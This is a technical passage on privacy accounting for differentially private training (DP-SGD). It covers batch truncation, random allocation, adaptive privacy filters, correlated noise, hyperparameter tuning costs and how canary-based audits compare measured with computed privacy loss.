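The direct fix is to use Poisson sampling, as the analysis assumes. This needs random access to the whole dataset, which is slow if the data do not fit in memory, and it produces batches of varying size, which many compilers and accelerators handle badly. Chua and colleagues solved the first problem by generating the batches in advance with parallel data-processing tools. For the second, they set a maximum batch size B, padded smaller batches with blank examples and cut larger ones down to B. At the same σ, models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained on shuffled data.

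Truncating a batch affects privacy, but padding it with blank examples does not. When a batch is already full, adding Bob's example pushes out someone else's, so the sum can change by 2C instead of C.

The first analysis of truncation treats every overflow as a failure. If η is the probability that any batch in the run exceeds the maximum size B, truncation raises δ by at most e^ε·η. In the MNIST run, batches average 600 images with a standard deviation of 24. Under this bound, keeping the increase in δ to at most 10⁻⁶ over 10,000 steps requires a B of about 765, so padding fills more than a fifth of the average batch.

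Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, counts the doubled sensitivity only in the steps where it can occur. The probability of an overflow depends on the dataset's size, not its contents, so an accountant can mix the loss distributions for sensitivity C and 2C in the right proportions. With B = 650, padding falls to 8% of the batch, and about 2% of the steps in the MNIST run overflow. These overflows raise ε from 0.95 to 0.99 under the Gaussian approximation.

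Ganesh warns that the result holds for a particular dataset size n, whereas ordinary Poisson sampling has the same guarantee for every n. This matters under addition and removal, where neighbouring datasets differ in size, and he advises against combining the bound with the guarantees of other mechanisms. If a blank record replaces the real one, both datasets have the same size and this problem does not arise.

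Batch sizes must also stay secret, as they must for a single step. This is easy when one organisation holds all the data, but harder in federated training, where many devices send contributions to a server that can count the messages. In *Counting on Dummies*, Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026) propose adding a random number of dummy contributions, each a zero vector, to every batch. The server then sees only the total count. Given that count, the neighbouring dataset has one more dummy in Bob's place, so the sensitivity remains C even if the server truncates the batch.

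In experiments, the best dummy distribution raised the privacy loss by less than 1% once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. For batches like those in the MNIST run, that would be about 24 dummies for every 600 images.

### Random allocation

Another repair is to switch to random allocation, also called balls-and-bins sampling, which is as convenient as shuffling but easier to analyse. It assigns each record to one randomly chosen step of each epoch, independently of all other records. As with shuffling, every record takes part exactly once per epoch, but Bob's position no longer affects anyone else's, so the attack above fails.

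Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, reported that models trained this way are about as accurate as models trained with shuffling at the same noise, and that their privacy is similar to or better than with Poisson sampling. Their evidence on privacy came from simulations. Feldman and Shenfeld (2025), in *Privacy amplification by random allocation*, gave the first provable guarantees, typically within 10% of those for Poisson sampling. They also noted that Poisson sampling at a rate of 1/t misses about 37% of the records over t steps, since (1 − 1/t)^t ≈ 1/e.

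Later analyses favour random allocation more clearly. *Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) considers a general version in which each record takes part in exactly k of T steps. When σ is small, the largest term in the privacy loss is the number of times the training uses Bob's record, divided by 2σ². Random allocation fixes this number at k, whereas Poisson sampling lets it vary. In a Poisson-sampled run that uses each record ten times on average, about one record in 290 takes part at least 20 times, which at least doubles the term.

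In tests on more than 60 configurations, this reduced the necessary noise by up to 9.6% where noise was low, but the two schemes are equivalent at high noise.

We still cannot use a Poisson accountant for a random-allocation run. Over t steps, Poisson sampling leaves Bob out of every batch with probability (1 − q)^t, so any output is at least (1 − q)^t times as likely with his record as without it. This limits how strongly any output can indicate that he is absent. Random allocation always uses his record, so it has no such limit. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) proves that the Poisson loss distribution therefore does not bound that of random allocation everywhere. Safe composition over several epochs would require such a bound.

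The practical solution for random allocation is a dedicated accountant. Feldman and Shenfeld (2026) describe one in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* that takes 0.012 seconds in a setting where their previous program typically needed more than an hour for an accurate answer. They report that random allocation is slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all regimes.

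Ertan and van Dijk's closed-form calibration, from October 2026, also assumes random allocation, but it limits attack accuracy instead of ε. Their paper also computes the worst-case attack accuracy exactly. Calibrating with the exact value instead of the formula reduced the noise by 13% to 20% in their main experiments and raised model accuracy by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points.

The proof requires the analyst to fix the following without looking at the data: the padded dataset size, the numbers of steps and epochs, σ, C, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the distribution of the initial model. A step that receives no records must still add noise and update the model.

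The conditions also exclude batch normalisation, which rescales each example's values by the mean and variance of its batch. With this layer, one person's record changes the gradients of everyone else in the batch, so clipping that person's gradient no longer limits their effect to the clipping threshold C. The same problem arises in DP-SGD with Poisson sampling. Group normalisation avoids it by using only the values of a single example.

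### Stopping early and changing the noise

Advanced composition lets each query depend on earlier answers, but the analyst must fix the number of queries and the ε of each in advance. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, called this requirement an important and generally overlooked caveat. In DP-SGD, the analyst must likewise fix σ, q and T before training.

Stopping early is harmless if the analyst reports the ε for the full planned run. Anyone who sees all T noisy sums can discard the later ones, so the guarantee for T steps covers a shorter run. A problem arises if the analyst stops after 3,000 of 10,000 steps because the results look good and then reports the ε for 3,000 steps, or lowers σ halfway through because progress has stalled. If the analyst bases either decision on accuracy measured on private records, that measurement is also a query and needs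 its own noise.

Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for such cases. A privacy filter is a stopping rule that halts the process before it exceeds the analyst's total budget, even if the analyst chooses each ε based on the results so far. A privacy odometer has no budget and gives a running upper bound on the privacy loss. This bound must hold at every step simultaneously, except with a small probability.

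Rogers and colleagues proved that putting the ε values actually used into a composition theorem, the obvious approach to both, works for basic composition but not, in general, for advanced composition. The difficulty for an odometer is that the total loss behaves like a random walk. At any fixed k, the loss exceeds the theorem's bound with probability at most δ′, but an analyst can check it at every k and stop the first time it crosses the bound. The peaks of a random walk grow faster than √k by a factor of about √(ln ln k), so a bound that grows only with √k eventually fails. Rogers and colleagues showed that in some settings every valid odometer must include such a factor in its bound.

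A filter avoids this cost because its budget is fixed. The proof extends the argument for concentrated differential privacy. Whatever the history, the next loss satisfies E[e^(tL_j)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ε_j²/2), where ε_j may depend on that history. It follows that the expected value of

exp(t·ΣL_j − t(t+1)·Σε_j²/2)

never rises above 1. If the filter keeps Σε_j²/2 below a fixed ρ on every possible path, then E[e^(tL)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ) for the total loss L. This is the same bound as for parameters fixed in advance, so the resulting guarantee is also the same.

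Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, proved this in general. For pure mechanisms, the analyst may continue as long as

√(2 ln(1/δ′)·Σε_j²) + ½·Σε_j² ≤ ε,

where the sums include the query about to run. This is advanced composition with the sharper mean term, including its constants. The filter of Rogers and colleagues had the same growth rate but much larger constants. Whitehouse and colleagues also built better odometers, which can match advanced composition at one chosen moment, or come within a doubly logarithmic factor of it at all times.

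For the insurer, a total guarantee of (1, 10⁻⁶) allows the squared ε values to sum to at most 0.0349. Suppose it has published 200 counts at ε = 0.01, which use up 0.02, and one of the answers is surprising. The remaining 0.0149 allows a more precise count at ε = 0.12, or five at ε = 0.05, even if the insurer had not planned them.

DP-SGD allows tighter filters based on the privacy loss of each step. If every step uses the full dataset, the analyst can add up 1/σ² over the steps and stop before the sum exceeds a fixed limit. With subsampling, the standard choice is a Rényi filter, which does the same with the log moments K(λ) at an order λ fixed in advance.

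In the MNIST run, the total budget at λ = 19 is 19 · 1.26 − 11.51 ≈ 12.4, and each step at σ = 4 uses 0.00124. If the analyst lowers σ to 3 after 5,000 steps, each later step uses 1.84 times as much, and the remaining budget lasts for about 2,700 more steps.

Numerical accountants do not offer this flexibility. The natural filter for full trade-off curves fails even for subsampled Gaussian steps, and Tran and colleagues conclude that the standard Fourier-transform method cannot simply track a run whose parameters depend on its results. The guarantee for an adaptive run is therefore weaker. With the MNIST budget, a Rényi filter certifies ε = 1.26, while a numerical accountant certifies ε = 0.95 for the fixed schedule.

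### Correlated noise

Every composition theorem so far assumes that each mechanism draws fresh noise. Feldman and colleagues give a minimal example of how privacy can fail when mechanisms share noise. One mechanism outputs f(x) + N, where N is random noise, and another outputs N. Each is private on its own, but subtracting the second output from the first reveals f(x) exactly.

Some training methods deliberately correlate the noise across steps, so that later steps cancel part of the noise added earlier. The parameters depend on the running sum of the noisy gradients, and this cancellation reduces the noise in that sum. These methods are called matrix factorisation or matrix mechanisms because a matrix describes the correlation.

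Two steps are enough to show the analysis. Let C = 1, let g₁ and g₂ be the sums of clipped gradients, and let z₁ and z₂ be independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. The algorithm publishes

y₁ = g₁ + z₁ and y₂ = g₂ + z₂ − ½z₁.

The noise in y₁ + y₂ is ½z₁ + z₂, with variance 1.25σ² instead of the usual 2σ².

Suppose Bob's record takes part only in the first step. Step-by-step accounting would charge him for y₁ alone, with sensitivity 1. But y₂ also contains information about z₁, and therefore about g₁. To count it, add half of y₁ to y₂, which gives

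y₂ + ½y₁ = ½g₁ + g₂ + z₂.

The pair (y₁, y₂ + ½y₁) carries the same information as the original outputs, and its two noise terms are independent. Bob's record changes the pair's mean by a vector of length √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118. The run is thus a single Gaussian release with sensitivity 1.118, and the exact Gaussian condition gives its ε. Raising σ by 12% restores the privacy guarantee that independent noise would give. The noise in the sum then has variance 1.56σ², where σ is the original value, compared with 2σ² for independent noise.

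If Bob takes part in both steps with the same gradient, the change is (1, 1.5), which has length 1.80, compared with 1.41 for independent noise. Raising σ to compensate brings the variance of the sum to 2.03σ², so the advantage disappears. Correlated noise works best when the steps a person takes part in are far apart.

For T steps, a T × T matrix W turns the correlated noise back into independent noise. The sensitivity is the largest length of W applied to any allowed pattern of Bob's contributions. If W is banded, an entry can be non-zero only when its row and column are within b steps of each other. When Bob's participations are at least b steps apart, their effects do not overlap, and k participations have √k times the sensitivity of one. As with independent noise, later gradients can still depend on earlier outputs.

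Subsampling is harder to combine with correlated noise because one step's output reveals something about who took part in another. For banded matrices, one solution is to divide the data into b groups and draw Poisson samples from each group in turn. The analysis then reduces to that of ordinary DP-SGD, and Ganesh extends his truncation bound to this case. The extension does not carry over to every scheme that spaces out participations. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) explains that when participants must wait before being sampled again, the number of available records changes from step to step, and it is hard to determine which number is the worst case for truncation.

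Random allocation works with any correlation matrix. *DP-λCGD* (2026) correlates noise through a matrix with a banded inverse and reports that random allocation is the only amplification scheme currently available for such matrices. Earlier work estimated the privacy guarantee by simulation, while *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) gives two procedures that compute bounds on it directly.

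### Hyperparameter trials

Analysts usually try several learning rates, clipping norms and batch sizes on the same records and keep the best model. The discarded runs also count toward the total privacy loss, because they affect which model the analyst releases. Twenty trials of the MNIST run have a total ε of about 5.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 0.95 for one.

That total would allow the analyst to publish all 20 models. Publishing only the best one can lose much less privacy. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar proved in 2019 that if the number of trials is drawn from a geometric distribution and each trial is ε-differentially private, then publishing the best result is 3ε-differentially private, however many trials there are on average.

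The proof is short. Suppose that after each trial the analyst stops with probability γ. Let p(y) be the probability that one trial produces the result y, let G(y) be the probability that it produces a better one, and let G⁺(y) = G(y) + p(y). Summing over the possible numbers of trials gives

P(best = y) = γ·p(y) / ((γ + (1 − γ)·G(y))·(γ + (1 − γ)·G⁺(y))).

Moving to a neighbouring dataset changes p, G and G⁺ each by a factor of at most e^ε. The numerator and the two factors in the denominator therefore each change by at most this factor, so the whole expression changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε).

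The result y includes the score used for the comparison, so the scoring must also be private or use public data. The number of trials must be random and remain secret. An analyst who keeps running trials until a score is good enough is not following this procedure.

DP-SGD does not satisfy pure differential privacy, so the factor of 3 does not apply to it directly. In 2022, Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke gave a version of the result for Rényi differential privacy that also allows other distributions for the number of trials. The simplest way to avoid the added privacy loss is to tune on public data that resemble the private records. Otherwise, the analyst should include the trials in the reported ε or state clearly that it leaves them out.

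### The unit of privacy

All these calculations protect one record. If Bob contributed five records to the MNIST run, we can remove them one at a time and apply the guarantee at each step. A guarantee of (ε, δ) for one record becomes

(mε, δ·(e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1))

for m records. For (0.95, 10⁻⁵) and m = 5, this is (4.75, 7 × 10⁻⁴). With 50 records, ε would be 47.5, which is no protection at all.

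The analyst can fix this by limiting each person's contribution before training. One way is to keep at most a few records per person and use the formula. Another is to group each person's records into one unit and clip their combined gradient, as we saw for an employee with many claims. Grouping also changes the sampling, since each step must include or omit all of a person's records together. For text, it can be hard to decide which records belong to whom. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence, so a fact about someone that appears in hundreds of sequences has much weaker protection.

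The US National Institute of Standards and Technology advises readers of its 2025 guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees, SP 800-226, to consider the unit of privacy together with ε, because the same ε can offer very different protection for a single event and for everything a person contributed. For the MNIST run, an adequate statement would be that the final training run is (0.95, 10⁻⁵)-differentially private for the addition or removal of one image, under Poisson sampling, and that this guarantee excludes any hyperparameter trials.

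### Interleaved mechanisms

In the composition experiment of Dwork and colleagues, each mechanism finishes before the next starts. Some private systems instead answer a series of questions and keep a hidden state between them. An analyst might question an insurer's system, then a hospital's, and then ask the insurer's system a question based on both answers.

Using several systems concurrently does not weaken the guarantee if each system is (ε, δ)-differentially private against any adaptive sequence of questions, draws its own independent randomness and has parameters fixed in advance. Salil Vadhan, Xin Lyu and others proved this between 2021 and 2023 by extending the simulation proof of advanced composition. A single draw of leaky randomised response is enough to reproduce a whole conversation with one system, however the analyst interleaves it with the others. Basic, advanced and optimal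 composition therefore give the same privacy totals as they do for mechanisms that run one after another.

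## Whether the bound overstates what the final model leaks

A composition theorem limits what an observer can learn from all the noisy sums in a training run, but most people see only the final model. The limit also applies to them, because the final model is a function of those sums. If the model reveals much less than the sums do, however, an analyst who sets σ with a privacy accountant adds more noise than is needed to protect the training data from people who see only the model.

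That noise lowers accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites private CIFAR-10 classifiers that reached only 60% accuracy at ε ≈ 1 and needed ε ≈ 8 to pass 80%, while ordinary training exceeds 99%. At ε = 8, one person's record can make an outcome about 3,000 times as likely, so a lower true figure would be reassuring.

### What a sum of steps reveals

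The simplest case is a linear loss, where each record has the same gradient at every step. Along the direction of Bob's gradient, and in units of the clipping norm C, the final model then reveals only the total of the T noisy sums. An observer has to distinguish

N(0, σ²T) from Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T),

where the binomial variable counts the batches that include Bob. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, prove that this pair gives the exact guarantee for the final model when the loss is linear.

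If every step uses the full dataset, hiding the steps adds no privacy. Bob's record shifts the total by √T/σ standard deviations, which is the same separation an observer would get from seeing all T sums.

With subsampling, ε is lower for someone who sees only the total than for someone who sees every step, but the size of the reduction varies greatly. In the MNIST run at σ = 4, Bob is in about 100 of the 10,000 batches and the total noise has a standard deviation of 400. The separation is 0.25, compared with 0.254 for someone who sees every step, so ε falls only from 0.95 to 0.93. With VaultGemma's settings, a sequence is in about four of 100,000 batches and the total noise has a standard deviation of 194, so the formula gives ε ≈ 0.12 instead of 2.0. Someone who sees every step may notice one of the four, since the sequence can shift that step's sum by 1.6 standard deviations, but in the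 total, the noise from all the other steps hides that shift.

Neural networks do not have linear losses, so the figure of 0.12 is not a guarantee for VaultGemma.

### Convex losses

For some convex losses there is a real theorem. It builds on privacy amplification by iteration, which Vitaly Feldman and others introduced in 2018. A small gradient step on a smooth convex loss is a contraction, meaning that it never moves two points further apart. Suppose two training runs differ by a distance d because one used Bob's record, and both then take the same m gradient steps with fresh noise. The noise in each step only has to hide a distance of d/m, because contraction stops the rest from growing. Hiding a shift x in Gaussian noise of standard deviation v costs a Rényi divergence of ax²/(2v²) at order a, so the total cost is

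m · a(d/m)²/(2v²) = ad²/(2mv²).

This is 1/m of the privacy loss from hiding d in a single step. A record that training used many steps ago is therefore better protected than one it just used.

Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used this to show that the privacy loss eventually stops growing. Their result requires each record's loss to be convex and smooth, with gradients no longer than C. The learning rate η must be at most 2/M, where M bounds how fast the gradient changes, and the algorithm must project the parameters back into a convex set of diameter D after every step. In the notation used here, the Rényi divergence of order a is then at most a constant times

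a·(q²/σ²)·min{T, Dn/(Cη)}.

Up to T* = Dn/(Cη) steps, this is the usual composition bound, and ε grows with √T. After T* steps, ε stays constant. The proof also restricts a and σ, but a numerical version of the bound does not need these restrictions.

The threshold has a simple interpretation. Bob's record moves the parameters by about ηC/n per step on average, so two runs need about Dn/(ηC) steps to reach opposite sides of the set. They cannot get any further apart. For a longer run, the proof ignores everything before the last m steps and assumes only that the two runs are at most D apart at that point. It then pays for two things:

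- Composition over the last m steps costs about a·q²m/σ², which grows with m.
- Hiding the initial distance D by iteration costs about aD²/(2mv²), where v = ησC/(qn) is the noise that one step adds to the parameters. This shrinks as m grows.

The two terms balance at m ≈ Dn/(Cη), which is T*. Altschuler and Talwar also prove a matching lower bound, so the threshold is correct up to a constant factor.

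Few practical runs reach T* steps. With a sensible learning rate, a single step has length at most ηC, which is well below the diameter D, so T* is larger than n. The MNIST run takes 10,000 steps on 60,000 images, and the VaultGemma run takes 100,000 steps on 12.7 billion sequences. Even if their losses were convex, this theorem would not justify a smaller σ for either.

Strong convexity lowers the threshold much more, because each step then brings the two runs closer together. The threshold no longer grows in proportion to n and falls to roughly 1/(ηκ) steps, apart from logarithmic factors, where κ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A regularised logistic regression could reach it within an ordinary run, as long as its gradients stay below C so that clipping never interferes with the contraction.

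### A loss function that stores every step

When the loss is not convex, two nearby points can lie on either side of a ridge, and the next gradient step may push them apart. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) uses this to construct a loss for which the final parameter reveals as much as the whole training run.

An observer who sees every step would add up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios,

ln(1 − q + q·p₁(v)/p₀(v)),

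where v is the noisy value from one step, and p₀ and p₁ are its densities without and with Bob's record in the batch. Annamalai's loss has a gradient that does this sum during training and stores the running total in the parameter's higher digits. At each step it decodes the parameter into the stored total and the latest noisy value, computes the log ratio for that value, adds it to the total and erases the value.

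For example, let q = 0.1 and σ = 1, and suppose the parameter is 371.3. Rounding to the nearest ten gives 370, which encodes a total of 0.37. The remaining 1.3 is the latest noisy value. Its log ratio is 0.116, which the loss rounds up to 0.12. The gradients subtract 1.3 and add 120, which moves the parameter to 490, and the next noisy value is added to that. Clipping does not prevent this, because each record in a large batch contributes only a tiny part of the update.

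Annamalai ran this 10,000 times on a dataset of zeros, adding one record equal to 1 in half of the runs. For computed values of ε from 1 to 10, the leakage from the final parameter matched the computed value. So no theorem can guarantee a smaller ε for the final model under every loss. But this loss is highly artificial, and Annamalai leaves open whether the losses used in practice have some property that rules out such storage.

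Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, found that leakage also depends on batch size. In their example, one person's record affects only the first step, and every later gradient pushes the parameter as far as clipping allows, to the right if the parameter is above C/2 and to the left otherwise. With large batches, these pushes are much larger than the noise, and the final parameter reveals as much as the first step did. With small batches and more noise, some of that information is lost, but the leakage levels off above zero, whereas for convex losses it would keep shrinking.

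If the parameters are confined to a set of diameter D, the noise in the last step alone limits the privacy loss, though the limit may be far too high to be useful. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (Asoodeh and Diaz, 2023) proves that the privacy loss of DP-SGD with projection converges without convexity or smoothness. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) gives bounds for smooth losses and some less smooth ones, which level off later and at a higher value than in the convex case. These results don't contradict Annamalai's example, which needs a parameter with enough range to store the total. Cebere and colleagues consider such a bounded set unrealistic for large neural networks.

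### How an audit measures ε

Since theory does not settle the matter for neural networks, researchers have tried to measure the leakage. A privacy audit trains many models with a chosen record, called a canary, and many without it. An attack then guesses which models used the canary, for example by checking whether the model's loss on it is below a threshold. If the attack has a false alarm rate f and a missed-detection rate m, the definition of differential privacy requires 1 − m ≤ e^ε·f + δ, so

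ε ≥ ln((1 − m − δ)/f).

The auditor has a finite number of models, so they must replace f and m with upper confidence limits. Suppose the attack makes no mistakes on 200 models trained with the canary and 200 trained without it. At 95% confidence, each error rate could be as high as 1.5%, so the audit proves only that ε ≥ 4.2. To prove ε ≥ 10, the auditor would need about 66,000 models of each kind, even if the attack made no mistakes.

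Most auditors avoid this by assuming that the trade-off between the two error rates has the shape it would have for Gaussian noise. They compute

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − f) − Φ⁻¹(m)

and convert μ to ε with the exact Gaussian condition. For the flawless attack on 400 models, this gives ε ≈ 27 at δ = 10⁻⁵ instead of 4.2. Modi and colleagues warn that the assumption can inflate the result, as can the common practice of choosing the attack's threshold on the same models that measure its error rates. Many published audit figures are therefore estimates and not proven lower bounds.

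### Audits that see every step

Pradhan and colleagues trace audits of DP-SGD back to Jayaraman and Evans, who in 2019 found a large gap between measured and computed ε. Milad Nasr and others closed the gap in 2021 by letting the auditor see every update and choose the whole dataset. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) achieved nearly the same result with ordinary datasets.

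In this kind of audit, the auditor inserts a gradient of length C and measures how far each noisy update points in that gradient's direction. Each step is a separate test, so two training runs provide enough data, whereas earlier audits needed thousands. The auditor then combines the steps with a composition theorem. The resulting estimates nearly match the computed ε, and auditors have used the method to find bugs in private training code that previous audits had missed.

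The bound is therefore nearly tight for an observer who sees every update. This can happen in federated learning, where participants or a server may see the model after each round.

### Audits of the final model

Cebere and colleagues also got tight results from the final model alone, under special conditions. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and put the canary's entire gradient in one parameter. The network has so many parameters that the ordinary records barely affect any one of them, so the auditor only has to check how far the canary's parameter moved. When the canary took part in all 250 steps, the audited ε matched the computed one, as the linear calculation for full batches predicts.

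They then spread the same 250 uses out to every 5th or every 25th step. The computed ε stayed the same, but the audited ε fell well below it. Noise from the steps in between accumulates in the chosen parameter, which would reduce the separation by factors of √5 and 5, respectively, if the canary did not affect the other gradients.

A real attacker can at most add a record, not a gradient. For this weaker attack, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, showed that the audited ε depends strongly on the starting parameters. They trained on full batches at a computed ε of 10. With ordinary random starting parameters, the audited ε was 3.41 for MNIST and 0.69 for CIFAR-10. When they started from a model already trained on similar data, so that the ordinary records had small gradients and the canary stood out, it rose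 to 6.48 for MNIST and 4.96 for CIFAR-10. When they privately trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, the audited ε was 8.30, and it was still 7.69 with ordinary starting parameters.

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues compared audits with both the accountant and the linear formula. They trained 1,024 image classifiers for each CIFAR-10 experiment. They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 on a dataset of conversations, using tokens that never appear in the data as canaries.

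| Model | Batch size | Computed ε | Linear formula | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches more than tripled the computed ε for Gemma 2 but hardly changed the other two columns.

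The newest audits still find a wide gap between the computed and audited ε. In August 2026, Modi and colleagues tested three kinds of canary at a computed ε of 10, with 400 models per audit and both of the practices that can inflate the result. The audited ε ranged from 2.45 to 3.46 for MNIST and from 0.47 to 2.93 for CIFAR-10. Other recent work reduces the computation that audits need. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) inserts many canaries into a single training run and models their scores as Gaussian, which extracts more information than turning each score into a yes-or-no guess.

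### Weak attacks or real slack

Part of the gap comes from weak attacks. Annamalai and De Cristofaro raised the CIFAR-10 estimate sevenfold at the same noise level, just by choosing different starting parameters. Earlier audits of the final model typically used a real record with a false label as the canary and the model's loss on it as the test. Cebere and colleagues point out that the gradient of such a canary may be shorter than C during parts of training, which weakens the attack. An auditor who chooses the whole dataset has more control, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that the artificial datasets used in such audits can ruin the model.

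A second experiment by Modi and colleagues shows that a low audited ε can be weak evidence of privacy. After every pass, they removed the records with the largest gradients from each class, up to a tenth of the training set in total. They proved that this leaves the computed guarantee unchanged, yet the audited ε in the six tests above fell to between 0 and 0.69. They then designed two groups of canary gradients that cancel each other unless the filter removes one group. With this attack, filtering raised the audited ε for the whole group of canaries from 4.43 to 27.26, the value a flawless attack on 400 models gives. The attack inserts gradients directly, and their attempts to reproduce it with real inputs failed.

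There is also evidence that the bound does overstate the leakage, mainly for small batches. The linear formula describes a canary that pushes in the same direction at every step, as in the strongest known attacks, and no attack on a realistic model has exceeded its value. For Gemma 2 with batches of 512, the formula accounts for 20 of the 24 units in the gap between the computed and audited ε. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with batches of 4,096, it accounts for less than 2 of about 6 units, and the rest could be due to weak attacks or to data easier to protect than the worst case.

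But the true ε can exceed the formula's value. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues give a small example with T = 3, q = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, where the formula gives ε = 2.222. Adding a regulariser that halves the parameters at every step raises the true value to 2.274. They also built a more elaborate example in which the final model's leakage reaches the accountant's bound.

In practice, both explanations are probably right, in proportions that depend on the run.

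### What this means for choosing σ

If weak attacks explain the gap, the accountant's σ is the right one. An analyst who lowers σ until an audit gives the target ε is relying on no one ever finding a better attack, and the model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

If the slack is real, σ could be smaller, but the size of the reduction would depend on the run. For the MNIST run with a target of (1.26, 10⁻⁵), the linear formula would reduce σ only from 3.12 to about 3.0. The large reductions would come in runs with low noise and a low sampling rate, such as VaultGemma's. Batch size would also matter less. The CIFAR-10 classifiers in the table had similar accuracy at all three batch sizes, between 78% and 80%, so the privacy accounting may account for much of the benefit of very large batches.

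For now, only the accountant's σ supports a claim of (ε, δ)-differential privacy for a neural network. An audit is still worth running to test the code, because a valid lower bound above the computed ε proves that something is wrong. The linear formula can help compare settings before training. Keeping the intermediate models secret is also sensible, since it can reduce the leakage and has no drawback, but it does not yet justify a smaller σ.
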